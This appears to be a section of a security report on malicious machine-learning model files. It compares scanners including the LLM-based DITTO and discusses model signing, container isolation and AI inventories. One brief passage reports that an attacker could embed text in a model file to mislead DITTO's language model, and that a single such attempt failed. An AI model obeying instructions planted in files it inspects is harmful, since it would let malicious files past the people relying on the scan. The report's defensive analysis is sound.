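| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 score | Seconds per file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO, average of three runs | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

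F1 combines precision, the share of a scanner's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of malicious files that set off an alarm. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. ModelScan's published rates imply that it caught 76 malicious files, missed seven and raised about 37 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 76 ÷ 113, or 0.67, its recall is 76 ÷ 83, or 0.92, and its F1 is 0.776.

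Those figures exclude every file that a scanner could not read. ModelScan could not read nine of the malicious files, and counting them as misses would lower its score to about 0.74. PickleScan caught all the malicious files it could read, but its score implies that about three in four of its alarms were false. In an earlier part of the study, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%).

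The benchmark favours DITTO in some ways, since DITTO's developers chose the files. About two thirds came from their own study of what existing scanners get wrong, which guided DITTO's design. They also built nine of the malicious files to exploit gaps in other scanners. Those nine made little difference to the F1 scores, because no rival could read seven of them, and leaving out the other two would raise ModelScan's score only to about 0.78. Most of DITTO's lead over PickleScan comes from its much lower false-alarm rate.

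The choice of harmless files matters more. The team included 685 files that had no scan result on Hugging Face and 21 that the hub had labelled "unsafe". It inspected them all and found them harmless, but they are unlikely to be typical model files. The team also reduced each scanner's output to a yes or no. The hub has a middle label, "caution", which it had given to about a third of the popular pickle-based files the team looked up, so some of PickleScan's false alarms may be mild warnings of this sort.

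Benchmark results can depend heavily on who builds the benchmark. Fickling's developers, Trail of Bits, reported false alarms on 1% of safe files, while Qin and colleagues reported them on 99.5%. The results most likely differ because the two groups tested different allowlists. Qin and colleagues describe a default list with only a few basic Python types, whereas Trail of Bits tested the longer list it had made for machine learning.

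DITTO's accuracy also depends on its language model, which is DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the main results. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real harm. It made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. In seven of the 20 false alarms across the three main runs, the model's verdict contradicted its reasoning.

An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. The team tried this once and DITTO still caught the file, but they say a more sophisticated attempt might work. Nobody designed the other malicious files to defeat DITTO, so the 0% miss rate applies to known kinds of attack.

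F1 also depends on how common malicious files are. They make up about one file in 11 in the benchmark, far more than on any hub. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 pickle files and one in 1,000 is malicious. DITTO would catch all ten malicious files and raise about 70 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.22. A small team could check those 80 files by hand. PickleScan would raise nearly 2,900 false alarms at its benchmark rate, and few hubs could check that many.

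### What a signature proves

A signature lets a user check that a model is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. The publisher then signs the hash with a private key that no one else holds, as *Sentry* (2025) describes. Anyone can recompute the hash from the downloaded file and check the signature with the publisher's public key.

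The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs the main project for signing models. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the project's software in April, with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer as partners, and OpenSSF (2025) announced a specification in June. The software can sign models of any size and format. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, it hashes every file in the model's repository and signs the list of hashes. The signature therefore also covers settings files and Python code, which safetensors does not protect.

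Long-lived private keys are easy to lose or steal, so the project recommends the Sigstore service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher logs in to prove her identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. If a dishonest employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry in the log.

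The table shows what a user would learn by checking the signature in different situations:

| What happened | Result of the check |
| --- | --- |
| Someone altered the file after the publisher signed it | The check fails |
| An impostor published a copy and signed it under his own name | The check succeeds, but shows a different name |
| The publisher's computer was already compromised when she signed | The check succeeds |
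| The publisher is the attacker | The check succeeds |
| Someone converted the model to another format | The old signature does not match the new file |

A signature shows who made a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. Hugging Face makes the same point about signed uploads to its hub. The vulnerable versions of Log4j were genuine Apache releases, so checking their origin would not have revealed the flaw. Signing would have been more useful against the repository that imitated an OpenAI release, but only for users who checked that the signer was OpenAI.

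Conversion further weakens the link between the original developer's signature and the file a user runs. Many people run quantised models, which store each number in fewer bits, and someone other than the original developer often makes them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the resulting problem a "verifiability gap". Whoever makes the new file can sign it, but users then have to trust that person as well.

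Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed everything it publishes in its own model catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle hub is adopting the standard. Users have been slower to check signatures. OpenSSF wants signatures checked when a publisher uploads a model, when a company deploys it and when a developer builds another model from it. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement "remains manual" when servers download models. One add-on can check signatures before a program starts, but only if an operator has marked the program for checking.

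### Loading a model in isolation

PyTorch advises people to run untrusted models in a container or a virtual machine. A container isolates a program but shares the computer's operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own. This advice applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. A loader needs to read one file, use memory and a processor, and return the model. It doesn't need the user's documents, access keys or internet connection, but on most machines it can reach all of them because it runs with the user's permissions.

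The malicious files that researchers have found on hubs mostly depend on those extra powers:

| What the file tries to do | Effect in a container without network access or credentials |
| --- | --- |
| Open a reverse shell | Fails, because it cannot connect to the attacker |
| Send passwords and access keys to a server | Fails, because there are none to read and no way to send them |
| Crash the program or use up memory | Affects only the container, if the operator has set limits |
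| Change the model or its answers | Still works |
| Escape through a flaw in the operating system | Might work, and is harder from a virtual machine |

Isolation therefore works against the most common attacks, whether the malicious instructions are in a pickle file, a settings file or a Python script. It also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws, such as another memory error in PyTorch's restricted mode. A container without a network connection blocks a reverse shell however it starts, whereas a scanner or an allowlist has to recognise something about the file.

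The main drawback of isolation is inconvenience. Someone has to download the model in a separate step, because the container has no network access. A model that answers customers' requests needs some network connection, so its operator has to allow that traffic and block the rest. Large models need graphics processors, and giving a container access to them exposes more of the computer's software to the model file. Many developers work in notebooks that can read all their files, and a developer trying out ten models in an afternoon is unlikely to set up ten containers.

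A container also provides little protection if its operator gives it too much access. LMCache's official containers ran as root, and the project's example configuration opened them to the network. PyTorch advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even inside a sandbox. A hospital can't follow that advice if it wants an untrusted model to summarise patients' records, because the model has to read them.

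Isolation takes the least effort when it is used to convert old files. A developer can open a pickle file once in a virtual machine with no network, save the weights as safetensors, copy out only that file and delete the machine. Any malicious instructions in the pickle file run where there is nothing to steal, and the safetensors loader checks the new file's structure. The instructions could still have changed the weights, so the developer has to test the model as she would any model from an untrusted source.

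### Inventories of software and models

After Log4j, many companies couldn't quickly find their vulnerable code. *CSRB Review*, the Cyber Safety Review Board's summary of its findings, recommends that organisations keep accurate inventories of their computers and applications. It also calls for better tools for software bills of materials (SBOMs), machine-readable lists of a program's components. A company with complete SBOMs could have searched them for log4j-core in minutes.

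Current guidance covers the Log4j case well. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from 13 other countries helped to write, calls for listing all components, including transitive dependencies at any depth. The full list is meant to let a recipient conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect her if the flawed component isn't on it.

That conclusion isn't safe for model files. The guidance lets authors omit "non-code files" and adds no entries for AI systems, so a vendor could reasonably treat a `.pt` file as data and leave it out, even though loading it can run code.

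In May 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies addressed models separately, listing 13 entries for each model, including its name, version, producer and a hash of the weights or model file (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The hash is the most useful entry for security. When a hub finds a malicious file, a company could search its inventory for the file's hash and find copies that someone had renamed or downloaded from another site. The list has no separate entry for the file's format or for how a program loads it.

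The G7 list is voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, that this makes the list hard to treat as a baseline. They note that the two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already describe models, but call the practice "nascent" and say there is no broad agreement on what an inventory of AI components must include.

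Inventory tools are also incomplete. The documentation for Syft, a widely used inventory tool from the company Anchore, lists two kinds of AI file that it detects, GGUF and safetensors. Syft's developers may have started with these because both begin with a structured description that a tool can read quickly. As a result, Syft detects the formats that are safest to load but, as far as its documentation shows, not pickle.

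In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much information is available for model inventories. They used a tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to generate an inventory for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The basic required fields were always complete, which is encouraging because a security team needs to identify a model before anything else. Most inventories lacked details such as known limitations and safety risks. Because the researchers made the inventories themselves, the study doesn't show how many companies keep one.

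Even a perfect inventory would have missed Flair's unsafe setting. It would have listed the versions of Flair and PyTorch and the hash of the model file, none of which shows that Flair turns the restricted mode off. The inventory could have helped identify the problem only after someone published an advisory about Flair. An inventory that a company makes before a program runs also won't include files that the program downloads later.

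### What an indirect user gets without acting

The Flair user who typed "ner" has never looked at a model's page, checked a signature or set up a container. What each measure does for her depends on other people:

| Measure | What she gets if she does nothing | Who could make it automatic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning by the hub | Protection if the hub removes a malicious file before she downloads it | The hub |
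| Scanning inside her program | Nothing, unless a developer has turned it on | Developers of the program or its libraries |
| Signing | Nothing, unless some software checks the signature | Developers of libraries that download models |
| Isolation | Nothing on her own laptop, but real protection if her employer or cloud service isolates its programs | Whoever runs the machines |
| Inventories | Nothing when the file loads, but perhaps an earlier warning | Vendors and security teams |

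Scanning by the hub is the only one of these measures that can help a model's user without action by anyone between the hub and the user, and it helps only if the hub acts in time. Hugging Face shows its warnings on a web page that the user has no reason to visit. An imitation OpenAI release became one of the site's most popular repositories before Hugging Face removed it.

Fickling gives users of a finished program nearly automatic protection. According to Trail of Bits, one line at the start of the program makes Python check every import in a pickle file against the allowlist. This should also cover calls inside libraries that the developer didn't write, including calls that turn off PyTorch's restricted mode. Used this way, Fickling works as a restricted loader, and like other restricted loaders it won't open some harmless files. The developer can add to the allowlist, but first she has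 to know that her program loads pickle files.

Flair's maintainers could protect the user from altered files without any signing system. Their code already chooses which file "ner" refers to, so it could also contain that file's hash and refuse to load a file that doesn't match. If an attacker replaced the file on the hub, the user would then get an error message, and the attacker's code would not run. This would not help with a model that the user names herself, because the maintainers can't record hashes for files they have never seen.
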